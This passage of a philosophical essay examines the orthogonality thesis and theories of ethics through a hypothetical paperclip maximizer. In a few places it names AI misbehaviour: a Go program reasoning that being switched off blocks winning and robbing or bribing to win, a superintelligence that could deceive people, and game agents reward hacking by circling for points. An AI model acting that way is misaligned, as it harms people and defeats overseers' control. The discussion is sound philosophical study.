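The missionary could likewise give up, try to save whatever is most like a soul, or ask why he cared about souls. Perhaps he didn't want anyone to suffer forever, in which case he might now try to relieve ordinary suffering. Yudkowsky finds this last approach the most appealing when a theory rests on a factual mistake. But he grants that an agent could consistently settle on any of the three, so the missionary has to rely on his intuitions while he is still confused, and different intuitions could lead him to different ends.

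An agent who goes back to earlier intuitions can also discard too much. Yudkowsky notes that the belief that God created souls equal seems to have contributed to opposition to slavery. If Bob discarded every value he owed to his Christian upbringing, he might lose his belief in equal rights along with his opposition to abortion.

### Agents with a written goal

Carlsmith imagines a version of Clippy whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips" in a slot in its program, and whose choices all depend on what is in the slot. We could find out what Clippy values by reading the slot, without asking what it would value on reflection.

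This Clippy can make mistakes about means, such as buying the wrong wire. But it hasn't rejected an upbringing and has no theory of what makes things right, so it can't make most of Bob's mistakes about ends. If a fault changed "paperclips" to "pencils" in the slot, Clippy would become a pencil maximizer and wouldn't be mistaken about wanting pencils.

Clippy could still be wrong about its final goal if it had to work out what that goal was. Suppose the slot contains an instruction to maximize paperclips if a certain digit of pi is even and pencils if it is odd, and nobody has calculated that digit yet. Clippy might miscalculate it and report that it wants paperclips when its program is to make pencils. Bob can be wrong about his standards in much the same way. But there may be no correct answer about what Elena would value on reflection, whereas the digit of pi is the same whichever method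 Clippy uses to calculate it.

Even a written goal can refer to something that doesn't exist. If Clippy's goal defines paperclips in terms that its new physics doesn't contain, Clippy has no earlier feelings about paperclips to consult. De Blanc suggests that programmers could provide a translation before they turn the agent on. Clippy would then follow that translation even if it turned out to count thumbtacks as paperclips. Its programmers could object that they meant something else, but Clippy would have no reason to change the translation.

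## What the orthogonality thesis does and does not show

If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is true, Clippy's programmers can't rely on a sufficiently intelligent Clippy to notice that it is silly to count thumbtacks as paperclips, or to care so much about paperclips at all, and to find something better to do. It doesn't follow that no goal is better than any other, which is a different claim, though some people take the thesis to show this.

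### Bostrom's claim

Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, and claims that an agent could in principle exist at more or less every point. A brilliant planner could want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi forever.

In the orthogonality thesis, intelligence means skill at achieving ends, and doesn't include judging whether an end is worth having. Some philosophers prefer a definition under which no agent devoted to making paperclips could count as intelligent. Yudkowsky replies that this makes no practical difference, because a paperclip maximizer that can surround a star with machines that capture its energy is just as powerful whether or not we call it intelligent.

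The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple agent may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an agent that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong points out in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis is therefore false if taken literally. He defends a narrower version, on which highly intelligent agents can have almost any final goal that doesn't refer to their own intelligence and isn't too complicated to use. An agent that needed twenty years to check what its goal was couldn't get much done. The goal of making paperclips meets both conditions, so the narrower version still allows it.

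Hume's theory of motivation would support the thesis. If no belief can move an agent without a desire, Clippy could learn every fact there is, including facts about what is good, and still want only paperclips. But Hume's theory is controversial, and Bostrom describes three ways his thesis could be true even if Hume is wrong:

- Beliefs about what is good might move an agent by themselves, but a strong enough desire could outweigh them. Clippy might feel some reluctance to hurt a stranger and hurt him anyway.
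- Some beliefs might move anyone who had them, but an agent could be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs.
- An AI might work so differently from a human being that it had nothing much like beliefs or desires, and still steer the world toward paperclips.

Bostrom adds that there could even be moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them. Full understanding might require some faculty that an excellent planner can lack. He doesn't show that any of these possibilities is real, but someone who wants to refute the thesis by refuting Hume would have to rule them all out.

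### Weak and strong forms

Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that for any feasible goal, some possible agent pursues it intelligently. The strong form is that such an agent need not be any more complicated, inefficient or confused than other agents, and that pursuing the goal is only as hard as working out how to achieve it.

To make this plausible, he imagines that powerful aliens offer us a galaxy's worth of resources for every paperclip we make. We could earn the reward without special difficulty. We would mine ore, build factories and remember to eat, and we would keep asking how many paperclips each plan would produce and how to find a plan that produces more. Clippy has to answer the same two questions, although nobody is paying it. But if the aliens wanted the number of apples on a table to be both odd and even, we couldn't do it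 however much they paid us, and no agent could achieve that goal for its own sake either.

Both of Clippy's questions are factual. It never has to consider what is good, so it doesn't need to have false views about it. It turns people into paperclips because it has worked out that there will then be more paperclips, not because it judges that people's lives have little value.

Clippy could be a good scientist without curiosity, and would have reason to study electromagnetism as well as wire. If we can see that studying electromagnetism would eventually lead to more paperclips, a good planner can see this too, and would study it for that reason.

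Armstrong argues that denying even the weak form requires extraordinary claims. Someone who says that no efficient agent could have a certain goal must also say that a rich and well-trained society would fail to build such an agent, even if it had a million years to try and a powerful being had threatened to destroy it for failing. They must also say that no training or evolutionary process could produce one.

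The strong form is easier to doubt. We could make paperclips if we were paid to, which shows that the planning is manageable, but it doesn't show that an agent could keep wanting paperclips for their own sake while it repeatedly redesigned itself. Yudkowsky accepts that such a special difficulty would count against the thesis, but he was about 99 percent confident in it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on his article, thought this far too high, even for a weaker version in which an agent with an unusual goal only has to be half as efficient as its rivals. Among other things, he worried that systems that simply want to reproduce and gain influence might have a basic advantage. He also thought the thesis was much more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips, so its failure wouldn't necessarily be good news for humans.

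### From possible agents to moral truth

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about which agents could exist, not whether those agents' goals are correct. Perhaps there could also be a mind that was superb at chess and insisted that 2 + 2 = 5, but that wouldn't make every answer in arithmetic equally correct. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) explain the thesis as the claim that intelligent agents can have many different goals, "and any goal is as good as any other". Bostrom doesn't claim the second part, and Müller and Cannon later treat it as an extra assumption.

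A mind that gets arithmetic wrong will build bridges that fall down, while Clippy's goal doesn't stop it from building anything. Yudkowsky uses this difference to explain why his arguments for the strong form don't also show that bad arithmetic is harmless. But the difference is only in whether something hinders an agent. A false belief about the number of planets in a distant galaxy may never hinder the person who holds it, and a final goal could likewise be incorrect without making the agent any worse at achieving it.

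The orthogonality thesis implies that no goal is incorrect only if we add another premise, such as that any sufficiently intelligent agent would realize if its goal was incorrect and drop it. A moral realist can reject this premise. She can say that the stranger's agony gives Clippy a reason to stop, and that Clippy, though very capable, doesn't respond to that reason.

People also make a mistake in the other direction, and infer from the existence of moral truths that a superintelligence would follow them. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, lists what this inference needs:

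1. There is an objectively true morality.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what it is must act on it.

He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is skeptical of it. Someone could accept the first claim but think that some minds can't discover moral truths, however good they are at planning. Someone could also accept the first two claims but think that Clippy would use the moral truth only to predict what humans will do. The third claim also has to be strong, because if moral knowledge moved Clippy only a little, its desire for paperclips could still outweigh that knowledge.

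Even all three claims together wouldn't guarantee that humans survive. Häggström recalls an example of Bostrom's in which the true morality is to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so an AI that followed this morality would turn them into something better at feeling it. Bostrom suggested a compromise if we could choose the AI's values: we would keep the Milky Way for ourselves and let the AI have almost everything else.

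Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, thinks of an AI's changing goals as a path and asks where such paths could end. They might all lead to one goal, to a few, or to almost any goal, or the goals might never settle. Whether all paths lead to one goal is a separate question from whether there are moral truths, so both, either or neither could be true.

| | Highly intelligent agents end up with the same goal | Highly intelligent agents keep different goals |
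|---|---|---|
| There are moral truths | They might all learn that agony is bad, and Clippy would give up paperclips to prevent it | Clippy learns that it is wrong to cause agony and carries on |
| There are no moral truths | Competition might eliminate every agent that doesn't want influence above all | Clippy makes paperclips, the pencil maximizer makes pencils, and neither goes against a moral truth |

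Agents could also converge on the wrong goal. For example, even if there are moral truths, competition could leave only agents that care about influence.

If we could watch many superintelligent agents, we would learn whether their goals converge, but we might not learn whether there are moral truths. Convergence would be some evidence of moral truth if the agents had started with very different goals and nothing else, such as competition or similar training, explained why they ended up agreeing. A lack of convergence would be evidence against moral truth only to the extent that we expected such truths to be easy to discover and hard to ignore.

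### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon focus on an argument that AI could cause human extinction. Its two premises are that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. To escape human control, an AI would need general intelligence like ours but greater, and people with general intelligence can reflect on their goals. For example, an adult playing chess with a child can decide it would be better to let the child win. They think the orthogonality thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence, the skill of achieving a goal that someone else has set.

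Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. People who worry about such systems assume it could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also work out that keeping promises is better than breaking them, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. It seems arbitrary to say that its reasoning would stop short of ethics.

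Häggström replies that AlphaGo+++ could consider all these ideas, but whether it would accept them depends on whether they are true, since a more intelligent agent should be less likely to believe falsehoods. For example, the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, is false if it means that the AI would win fewer games. If it means that there would be less pleasure in the world relative to suffering, the AI could recognize that the claim is true and still care only about Go.

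The first half of this reply isn't very convincing, because Müller and Cannon presumably aren't talking about Go when they say that one thing is better than another. The second half is enough. AlphaGo+++ acts on the thought about being turned off because being turned off would stop it from winning games, whereas breaking a promise might not affect its winning at all. So the line isn't arbitrary, because it separates considerations that affect the program's goal from considerations that don't, and the program can understand both kinds.

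The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a brilliant paperclip maximizer couldn't rise above its narrow outlook and decide that preserving ecosystems was a better goal. Häggström answered that an AI that did this would never have had paperclips as its final goal. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a highly intelligent agent can have a stable final goal of that kind, which a believer in the Moral Realism Tall Order would deny.

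### Learning a final goal

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that Clippy would have to reason about its final goal simply to find out what it was. Does a staple count as a paperclip? Does a normal clip still count if nobody can ever use it because all the people and paper have become clips too? Programmers couldn't answer every such question in advance. Petersen's argument continues as follows:

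1. If programmers can't fully specify a complex final goal, the AI must learn what the goal is.
2. The best way to learn it is to look for the most coherent combination of possible goals and beliefs about the world.
3. A coherent agent treats the goals of its future selves as continuous with its own. Software can copy and rewrite itself, so for an AI there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant.
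4. The same connection runs backward from the AI to its designers, so their goals are relevant to what its own goal is. They presumably wanted useful paperclips.
5. The designers' goals are connected in similar ways to other people's, and forming one's own goals by looking for coherence among everyone's goals is close to ethical reasoning.

The fourth step seems the weakest. Clippy wants its descendants to care about paperclips because that will lead to more paperclips, but this gives it no reason to care about whatever its designers cared about. A woman may know exactly why her parents raised her to take over the family shop and still become a dentist, and her life need not be incoherent. If Clippy's goal was to make whatever its designers meant by "paperclips", it would have reason to ask what they meant, but then its good behavior would depend on how they had set up that goal.

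Petersen admits that the steps of his argument are much less plausible together than individually, and he puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30 percent. He also makes an exception for simple goals. If programmers could specify the exact alloy, shape and size of a paperclip, an AI that wanted as many of those paperclips as possible might have nothing to learn about its goal, and his argument wouldn't apply to it.

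### Discovering what is worth pursuing

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes a more direct case against the orthogonality thesis in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, arguing that an AI able to take over the world would surely know calculus and know that there can't be married bachelors. It can't have learned these things by observation alone, so it must be good at discovering more abstract truths. If there are moral truths, it should discover those as well. It would then realize that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't, just as a fully rational person would realize that pain on Tuesdays is as bad as pain on other days. The blogger is about 85 percent confident in moral realism and gives the thesis roughly even odds of being true.

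The post also has a good reply to people who support the thesis because we can easily imagine a brilliant paperclip maximizer. Being able to imagine an agent is weak evidence that we are likely to get one. We can also imagine someone who reasons superbly about everything except evolution, which he rejects, but we would still expect a superintelligent AI to accept evolution.

However, the man who rejects evolution has a false belief, and better reasoning tends to correct false beliefs. A moral discovery would change what Clippy does only if it changed what Clippy wants. The blogger thinks it would, because humans have overcome many of their evolved desires through reflection, and an AI that experienced pleasure would see that it was better than paperclips. But humans have many desires, so reflection can lead them to act on one desire over another. A commenter on the post gives the example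 of a child who stops stealing when he learns how much it hurts the victim. A psychopath could learn the same fact and keep stealing. The blogger answers that psychopaths are not perfectly rational, and that even they care about their own suffering. This is true of the psychopaths we know, but Clippy may not care about any suffering at all.

### Moral judgment without moral motivation

If motivational internalism is true, an AI that discovered the moral truth would have some motivation to follow it. Dung takes this argument seriously in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) because its premises, moral realism and internalism, are fairly popular. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 65 percent of metaethics specialists accepted or leaned toward moral realism, and 41 percent accepted or leaned toward internalism. But Dung notes that realists are probably more likely than others to reject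 internalism, so the proportion who accept both may be small.

Many internalists also hold only that moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and Clippy might be neither. For the sake of argument, Dung assumes the stronger view that moral judgments motivate everyone who makes them. He argues that even if this view is true, it doesn't ensure that a superintelligence would behave well, because it is about what counts as a moral judgment and doesn't predict what any agent will do.

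Imagine a professor of ethics who writes excellent papers and gives her friends wise advice, but feels no motivation at all to do what she says is right. A strong internalist can accept that she could exist but say that she isn't really judging anything to be right, and perhaps that by "right" she only means what other people call right. Now imagine a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism implies only that it didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong, which Dung says is "not comforting."

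An internalist might reply that this AI would lack an important kind of knowledge, and so wouldn't be superintelligent. But on the internalist's view, the AI lacks the right kind of motivation. It could still predict perfectly which acts people will condemn and why, and it would need nothing more to deceive them.

Dung thinks a critic of the thesis should instead try to show that an agent can't acquire certain abilities unless it has certain final goals. Reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI, gives some evidence against such a link. Developers choose a reward function, which scores what the system does, and the system learns to get high scores. It can become very good at earning almost any reward they choose, including a pointless one. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points forever by moving in circles instead of playing the game as their developers intended.

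This evidence has limits. Dung leaves open whether developers could use any reward at all to train the abilities needed to run a company or a laboratory. It is also harder to tell whether systems that learn without rewards have final goals, and what those goals are.

### What people expect of smarter machines

Many people expect intelligence and morality to go together. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine studies of this expectation, with a total of 3,895 participants. In one study, 695 people in Britain read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. The description said that experts had found the AI or the man to be extremely high or very low in one trait, either intelligence or morality. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how moral and how dangerous they expected it or him to be, along with other qualities.

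The participants expected a highly intelligent agent to be more moral, whether it was OmegaAI or Tom. The difference in intelligence accounted for about 12 percent of the variation in their ratings of morality, leaving aside variation due to other factors in the analysis. In another study, 739 people read about an agent with very low intelligence or morality, and then about a breakthrough that greatly increased that trait. When the agent became more intelligent, their ratings of its morality rose, by about 0.9 points more for the AI than for Tom.

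These participants may only have meant that a smarter AI would understand moral rules better, which is reasonable. So in later studies Myers and Everett defined intelligence as the ability to achieve whatever goals one has, and asked about moral understanding and moral motivation separately. People still expected a more intelligent agent to have more of both. They thought it would be better at predicting the good and bad effects of its actions and would care more about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair.

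The definition gave participants no information about OmegaAI's goals. They might have assumed that a company able to build such a capable AI would also have trained it to behave well, in which case their answers were sensible. But if people tend to assume that any intelligent agent has good motives, this could also help explain why many of them find it obvious that a brilliant Clippy would give up its goal. Still, in the study of 695 people, describing OmegaAI as highly intelligent didn't make it seem any less dangerous.

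### Capability and values in trained models

Intelligence and good values could tend to go together in practice even if it is possible to have one without the other. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people often confuse what is possible with what is likely. It is possible to be tall and light, but tall people still tend to weigh more. Bostrom and Armstrong mostly argue that intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. This doesn't show that an agent's intelligence is no evidence about its goals, or that most AI systems will have bad ones. When the writer asked forum readers what the thesis implies, 14 of 16 chose an answer on which intelligence and goals have little or no relationship. The name "orthogonality" does encourage this mistake, but the poll isn't strong evidence that readers made it, because most answered differently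 when the writer reworded the question.

Among today's AI systems, capability and agreement with human moral intuitions do seem to be related. Myers and Everett cite studies from 2025 and 2026 in which more capable models tended to agree more closely. They attribute this largely to developers training models on human feedback and testing them for bad behavior. They say that a highly capable model without this training, or one retrained to undo it, doesn't show the same agreement. If so, the relationship depends on developers' choices and could weaken if they stopped this work.

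Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they learn from text that people wrote and so absorb human values along with human knowledge. He also argues that no intelligence could work without values like these, because no machine can consider every possible action and effect, so it needs some sense of what is relevant.

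Language models plausibly pick up values from the text they are trained on. But an agent can have a good sense of what is relevant without caring about the things humans care about. A burglar quickly notices the features of a house that matter for his purposes, which aren't the ones the owner loves. Heylighen also thinks that language models have no goals of their own and get their goals from users' prompts. If that is right, the same model could help both a nurse and a swindler, unless the values it had absorbed prevented this. So his point about human text may indicate what to expect from language models, but it doesn't rule out another capable AI whose goal is to make paperclips.

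None of this evidence settles whether any values are correct. A model that closely agrees with human moral judgments may have good values, or it may only be good at predicting what people will say. Even if it has the values, it learned them from human writing and approval, so they are no more likely to be correct than the values of the humans it learned from. If a society of slaveholders had trained language models on its books and its citizens' approval, its most capable models might have been the best at defending slavery. A capable model with terrible values wouldn't show that values can't be mistaken, either. Developers could presumably train a capable model to insist that the Earth is flat, but that wouldn't show that there is no fact about the Earth's shape.

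## What theories of ethics say about a paperclip maximizer's goal

How Clippy acquired its goal doesn't settle whether the goal is mistaken. Suppose Clippy knows everything about wire, nerves and human opinion, has coherent preferences, and puts the stranger in agony to make one more paperclip. The main theories of ethics disagree about whether it has made a mistake and, if so, what kind, since it might act wrongly without having any false beliefs.

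### Realist answers

Non-naturalist realists such as Parfit think there are facts about what we have reason to do, and that they aren't the kind science studies. G. E. Moore gave a classic argument for this in *Principia Ethica* (1903). Someone who knows that revenge is pleasant can still sensibly ask whether it is good, so "good" doesn't just mean "pleasant", and Moore thought the same was true of every other natural property. But the argument doesn't show that goodness isn't a natural property, because people could once sensibly ask whether water was H2O, and it is. Non-naturalism's main attraction is that it lets us take at face value the thought that the stranger's agony counts against what Clippy is doing, whatever Clippy wants.

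According to non-naturalism, Clippy has a decisive reason to stop making paperclips and fails to respond to it. But it is hard to see how we could know such facts. We learn about wire because it affects our eyes and instruments. Non-natural facts don't seem to affect anything, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if our moral beliefs matched them. Non-naturalists often reply that we know mathematics without instruments too, but that comparison supports their view only if our moral intuitions are roughly as reliable as proofs.

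Naturalist realists avoid this problem by holding that moral facts are natural facts. For Railton, the right act is roughly the one that would be rational if everyone's interests counted equally. The stranger has a strong interest in avoiding agony, and nobody needs the paperclip, so Clippy acts wrongly. Clippy could confirm this empirically by studying people.

But Railton also thinks that an individual's reasons for acting depend on that individual's ends. Clippy may therefore have no reason to do what is right, like someone who knows that a move is illegal in chess but isn't playing chess. Many people would find this disappointing, because they think an act's wrongness gives everyone a reason not to do it. Naturalists also have to explain why "right" refers to this natural property and not a slightly different one. Philosophers illustrate this problem with an imagined planet called Moral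 Twin Earth.

### Truths that leave an agent cold

If a paperclip maximizer can know what matters and not care, perhaps humans can too. Carlsmith imagines that we ought, above all, to maximize helium. In his scenario, philosophers prove this and everyone understands the proof, but no human can see anything appealing about helium. Aliens who do care about it are appalled that we waste our time on games and love. Some people might make helium out of duty, or try to raise their children to like it.

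Carlsmith stipulates that these people understand everything there is to understand, so they haven't missed anything about helium. One of his readers said that in this situation they would conclude that their motivations were broken, and try to fix them. Carlsmith thinks this is sensible, but he still finds it strange that someone could understand all of reality and be unable to see what is good about helium.

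Other realists hold that anyone who fully understood what was good would want it. On this view, Clippy would stop once it fully understood the stranger's agony. Carlsmith finds this form of realism the most appealing, but he can't see how learning a fact could change an agent's desires regardless of what it wanted before. A realist seems to have to accept either that facts can do this in some unexplained way or that we may never care about what matters.

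Carlsmith considers this choice more important than the one between realism and its rivals. He imagines waking up in Hell, where demons tell him that God wants him to stay in his cage and not resist. If full understanding always leads people to want what they ought to do, he can be confident that the wisest version of himself would agree with whatever is right, whether that is submitting or escaping. If it doesn't, perhaps he ought to submit but could never see why.

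### Answers without independent moral facts

J. L. Mackie defends error theory in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). He thinks that when people call an act like Clippy's wrong, they mean that anyone must avoid it, whatever they want. He finds nothing in the world that could make this true. So the people who condemn Clippy make a mistake about morality that Clippy doesn't, though Clippy would make the same sort of mistake if it began to believe that it was morally obliged to make paperclips. Error theory would still allow Mackie to loathe Clippy and help to dismantle it.

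His argument may rule out too much. The fingerprints on the gun seem to give the detective a reason to suspect their owner, whatever the detective wants. If there are no reasons of this kind, there is no reason to believe error theory either. Some error theorists accept this and point out that a theory can be true even if nobody has a reason to believe it. Their position is consistent, but then it is unclear what they are doing when they argue for the theory.

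Expressivists can condemn Clippy in the same words as realists. Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard both claim they can speak of moral truth, because "It is true that causing agony is wrong" adds nothing to "Causing agony is wrong." Blackburn can also say that causing agony would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. He would be expressing opposition to agony in all situations, including that one. Gibbard treats questions about what one ought to do as questions about what to do, and we can ask these about positions we will never be in. If he plans not to hurt the stranger in the event that he is Clippy, he thinks Clippy ought not to hurt them.

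The condemnation comes from Blackburn's and Gibbard's own attitudes, not from expressivism. Someone who loved paperclips could accept the same theory and call Clippy's act right. Expressivists also have trouble with sentences such as "If torture is wrong, then building a torture machine is wrong." A person can say this without opposing torture, so "torture is wrong" doesn't express opposition there. But it must mean the same there as it does on its own, or we couldn't infer from "Torture is wrong" and the conditional sentence that building the machine is wrong. Philosophers call this the Frege-Geach problem, and they still dispute whether any expressivist has solved it.

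Relativists disagree about whose standards to apply to Clippy. In *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), Gilbert Harman considers beings from outer space who have no concern for human life. He thinks it would be odd to say that they ought not to hurt us, because this would imply that they have a reason not to. In his view, moral obligations come from implicit agreements, and these beings haven't made any with us. We would regard them as terrible enemies and fight them, and he could say the same about Clippy.

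Other relativists apply the standards of the speaker or the speaker's society, so we can truly say that Clippy acts wrongly. But if "wrong" means "forbidden by my society's standards", an abolitionist in a society that approved of slavery was mistaken when he called slavery wrong. A relativist could appeal to the speaker's personal standards instead, but then it is hard to explain how the speaker could be mistaken about anything those standards clearly settle.

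Street's constructivism treats Clippy much as it treats the coherent Caligula. If Clippy values paperclips and nothing else, it has reason to keep making them and makes no mistake in doing so. But if it only steers toward paperclips without valuing them, it has no evaluative standpoint and therefore no reason to do anything.

Korsgaard is also a constructivist, but she thinks every agent's standpoint commits it to morality. Her argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) goes roughly as follows:

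1. An agent who acts for a reason takes its end to be worth pursuing.
2. Ends are worth pursuing only because agents choose them.
3. So the agent must value its own capacity to choose ends.
4. Other agents have the same capacity, so it must value theirs too.

If this argument works, Clippy is inconsistent when it hurts the stranger. The last step is doubtful, because Clippy could value its own capacity to choose without valuing anyone else's, just as a man can value his own comfort without valuing his neighbor's. Clippy could also avoid the first step by never considering whether paperclips are worth making. In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), Enoch asks why something like Clippy should care if it isn't an agent in Korsgaard's sense. It could be a "shmagent", which is much like an agent but lacks whatever is supposed to commit agents to morality.

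### The Pebblesorters

Yudkowsky's theory is hard to place among these. He introduces part of it with a parable, *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008), about a species that cares only about making correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. The Pebblesorters can't say what makes a heap correct, but a reader may notice that they approve of heaps with a prime number of pebbles. A leader named Biko once declared that 91 was correct, and his followers built many heaps of that size. Centuries later, educated Pebblesorters came to think that 91 was incorrect and scattered those heaps. Two countries fought a war over heaps of 1,957 until a philosopher displayed a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19.

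These arguments are good, although the Pebblesorters don't know why. Neither number is prime, since 91 is 7 × 13 and 1,957 is 19 × 103. Some philosophers in the story, the Heap Relativists, think that opinions about heaps merely drift over time and that nothing makes 91 incorrect. They are wrong if "correct" refers to what the Pebblesorters have been tracking.

However, the Heap Relativists are right to warn that an artificial intelligence might build heaps of 8. Most Pebblesorters think that anything so clever would see that 8 is incorrect. A commenter on the story points out that a superintelligence would easily recognize that correct heaps are prime, so it would never build heaps of 8 if its makers had programmed it to build correct ones. But a machine with some other goal could know that 8 isn't prime and build the heap anyway.

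Yudkowsky thinks "right" similarly refers to a fixed standard, which humans track without being able to state it fully. In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), he says when humans argue about what is right, they are comparing rough guesses at what they would conclude if they knew all the facts and had a million years to think. The standard takes account of things like life, happiness and fairness. The Pebblesorters have a different standard, which he calls "p-right".

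Suppose a Pebblesorter sees a drowning child it could save, but finishes a heap of 101 pebbles instead. On Yudkowsky's view, this is wrong, and it is also p-right. The Pebblesorter and we can both know these two facts, but we care that the act is wrong, while the Pebblesorter cares that it is p-right. Clippy likewise acts wrongly when it hurts the stranger, and it could know this as well as we do, but the knowledge doesn't motivate it.

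### Whether a fixed standard is a form of relativism

Yudkowsky denies that he is a relativist. He thinks "right" refers to the same thing whoever says it, much as "Boston" does, whereas a relativist thinks its reference changes with the speaker, much as that of "here" does. On his view, a Pebblesorter who praises a heap of 101 pebbles is using a different word, accurately translated as "p-right", rather than using our word to say something true of its own species.

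He also denies that changing what people want would change what is right. If everyone took a pill that made them love murder, murder would still be wrong, because "wrong" as we use it now refers to a standard that forbids murder. If what is right were whatever humans want at the time, an AI could do right by altering people until they wanted something easy to provide, which could be a disaster by the fixed standard.

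Yudkowsky thinks moral facts, such as the fact that a murder is terrible, hold whether or not anyone cares about them, just as a heap of five pebbles is prime whether or not anyone cares about primes. He chooses the human standard over the Pebblesorters', "not because it is the human one, but because it is right".

Critics on LessWrong reply that a Pebblesorter could say the same about its own standard, with "p-right" in place of "right". Some suggest that Yudkowsky should say "h-right", for "human-right", to avoid implying that his standard is more than the human one. One critic calls his position appraiser relativism, the kind of relativism that applies the speaker's standards.

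A defender answers that we don't need to say "h-right" any more than we need to say "h-Boston", or "h-evidence" to distinguish our evidence from the kind that would convince a creature who believed anything written in yellow. But that creature will soon make bad predictions and walk into things, and nothing comparable has to happen to a Pebblesorter. Another critic similarly says that we trust methods such as induction because we suspect they reflect how the universe works, and asks for a corresponding reason to trust our moral standard.

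Whether Yudkowsky is a relativist therefore depends on the definition of relativism. He isn't one if it means that the same moral claim can be true for one speaker and false for another. But he agrees with relativists that no argument is guaranteed to persuade every possible mind, and that a Pebblesorter isn't necessarily overlooking any fact.

Yudkowsky's position is harder to defend if people have different standards. A commenter suggests that he should call his standard "EY-right", after his initials. He answers that human minds are built alike, so many apparent differences in values might disappear with more knowledge and thought. That may be true of most people, but Elena's case suggests that even one person may not have a single standard to discover. If two people's values would never converge, either they mean different things by "right" or the word doesn't refer to anything definite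 where they differ.

The table below shows each theory's verdict on Clippy when it hurts the stranger.

| Theory | Does Clippy act wrongly? | Does it make a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-naturalist realism | Yes | Yes, it fails to respond to a decisive reason |
| Naturalist realism (Railton) | Yes | Perhaps not, since its own ends may give it no reason to stop |
| Error theory | No, because nothing is wrong | No |
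| Expressivism | The theory gives no verdict, but people who oppose causing agony will say yes | They can say it is mistaken about what to do, though not about any natural fact |
| Relativism (Harman) | No | No |
| Relativism (speaker's standards) | Yes, by ours | Not by its own standards |
| Constructivism (Street) | Perhaps, but it may have no reason to care | No |
| Constructivism (Korsgaard) | Yes | Yes, it is inconsistent, if it acts for reasons at all |
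| Yudkowsky's fixed standard | Yes | No, it knows the facts and isn't moved |

### Which standard to live by

If there are truths about what is right and truths about what is p-right, a person might wonder which to live by. *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (Eklund 2026) discusses a general version of this problem, which Eklund first raised in 2017. He imagines a community with a word, "ought*", that guides their actions just as "ought" guides ours, but applies to different actions. The Pebblesorters are roughly such a community. For example, it might be true that we ought to save the drowning child but ought* to finish the heap.

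We can say that we ought to do what we ought to do, but the Pebblesorters can say, just as truly, that one ought* to do what one ought* to do. If we say there are better reasons for saving the child, they can say there are better reasons* for finishing the heap. Each side has true beliefs and can use its own words to defend its way of life.

Eklund points out that a realist could accept all this. Some claims about what we ought to do would still be true independently of anyone's attitudes, and so would some claims about what we ought* to do. But many realists also want to say that reality itself favors saving the child. Eklund calls them "ardent" realists and doubts that they can explain what they mean. If they say that our concept is privileged because we ought to use it, the Pebblesorters' concept is privileged* in the same way. If they say it is privileged because it has some descriptive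 feature, such as being simpler, we can ask why we should live by the simpler concept.

An ardent realist might instead argue that the two communities must be talking about the same thing, perhaps because any word that guides action as "ought" does must refer to the same property. At least one community would then have many false beliefs about that property. R. M. Hare tried something like this for moral judgments. He argued that they prescribe actions, apply to everyone in similar circumstances and override other considerations. He then tried to use these features to derive a form of consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results. Eklund objects that the more detailed the role we assign to moral judgments, the easier it is to imagine a community whose judgments play a slightly different role. We could then ask whether to live by moral judgments or by theirs.

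The philosopher Camil Golub thinks expressivism can help. He argues that if the Pebblesorters' concept really competes with ours, we can use ordinary moral reasoning to show that our claims are true and theirs are false. Eklund asks what would make this so. If the answer is that the world is simply that way, any realist could give the same answer. If calling a claim true only expresses approval, then calling our own claims true shows only what we approve of, not what reality favors.

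Shamik Dasgupta raises a related problem for non-naturalists in *Normative Non-Naturalism and the Problem of Authority* (2017). If goodness is a basic property unlike any natural one, something should explain why we ought to promote it, and the name "goodness" doesn't. A non-naturalist can reply that explanations have to stop somewhere, and asking why we should promote what is good is like asking why bachelors are unmarried. But a Pebblesorter could give the same reply about p-goodness.

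Another option is to say that the remaining question has no factual answer. Someone who knows everything about what she ought and ought* to do still has to decide whether to save the child or finish the heap. On this view, which Eklund attributes to Justin Clarke-Doane and Olle Risberg, asking what to do is part of making that decision rather than looking for another fact. This seems to best explain why the question can still feel open once she knows all the facts. Her choice needn't feel arbitrary, because she may care a great deal about the child and not at all about heaps. But the view means that a Pebblesorter can make the opposite choice without being wrong about anything, which ardent realists hoped to avoid.

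### What philosophers believe

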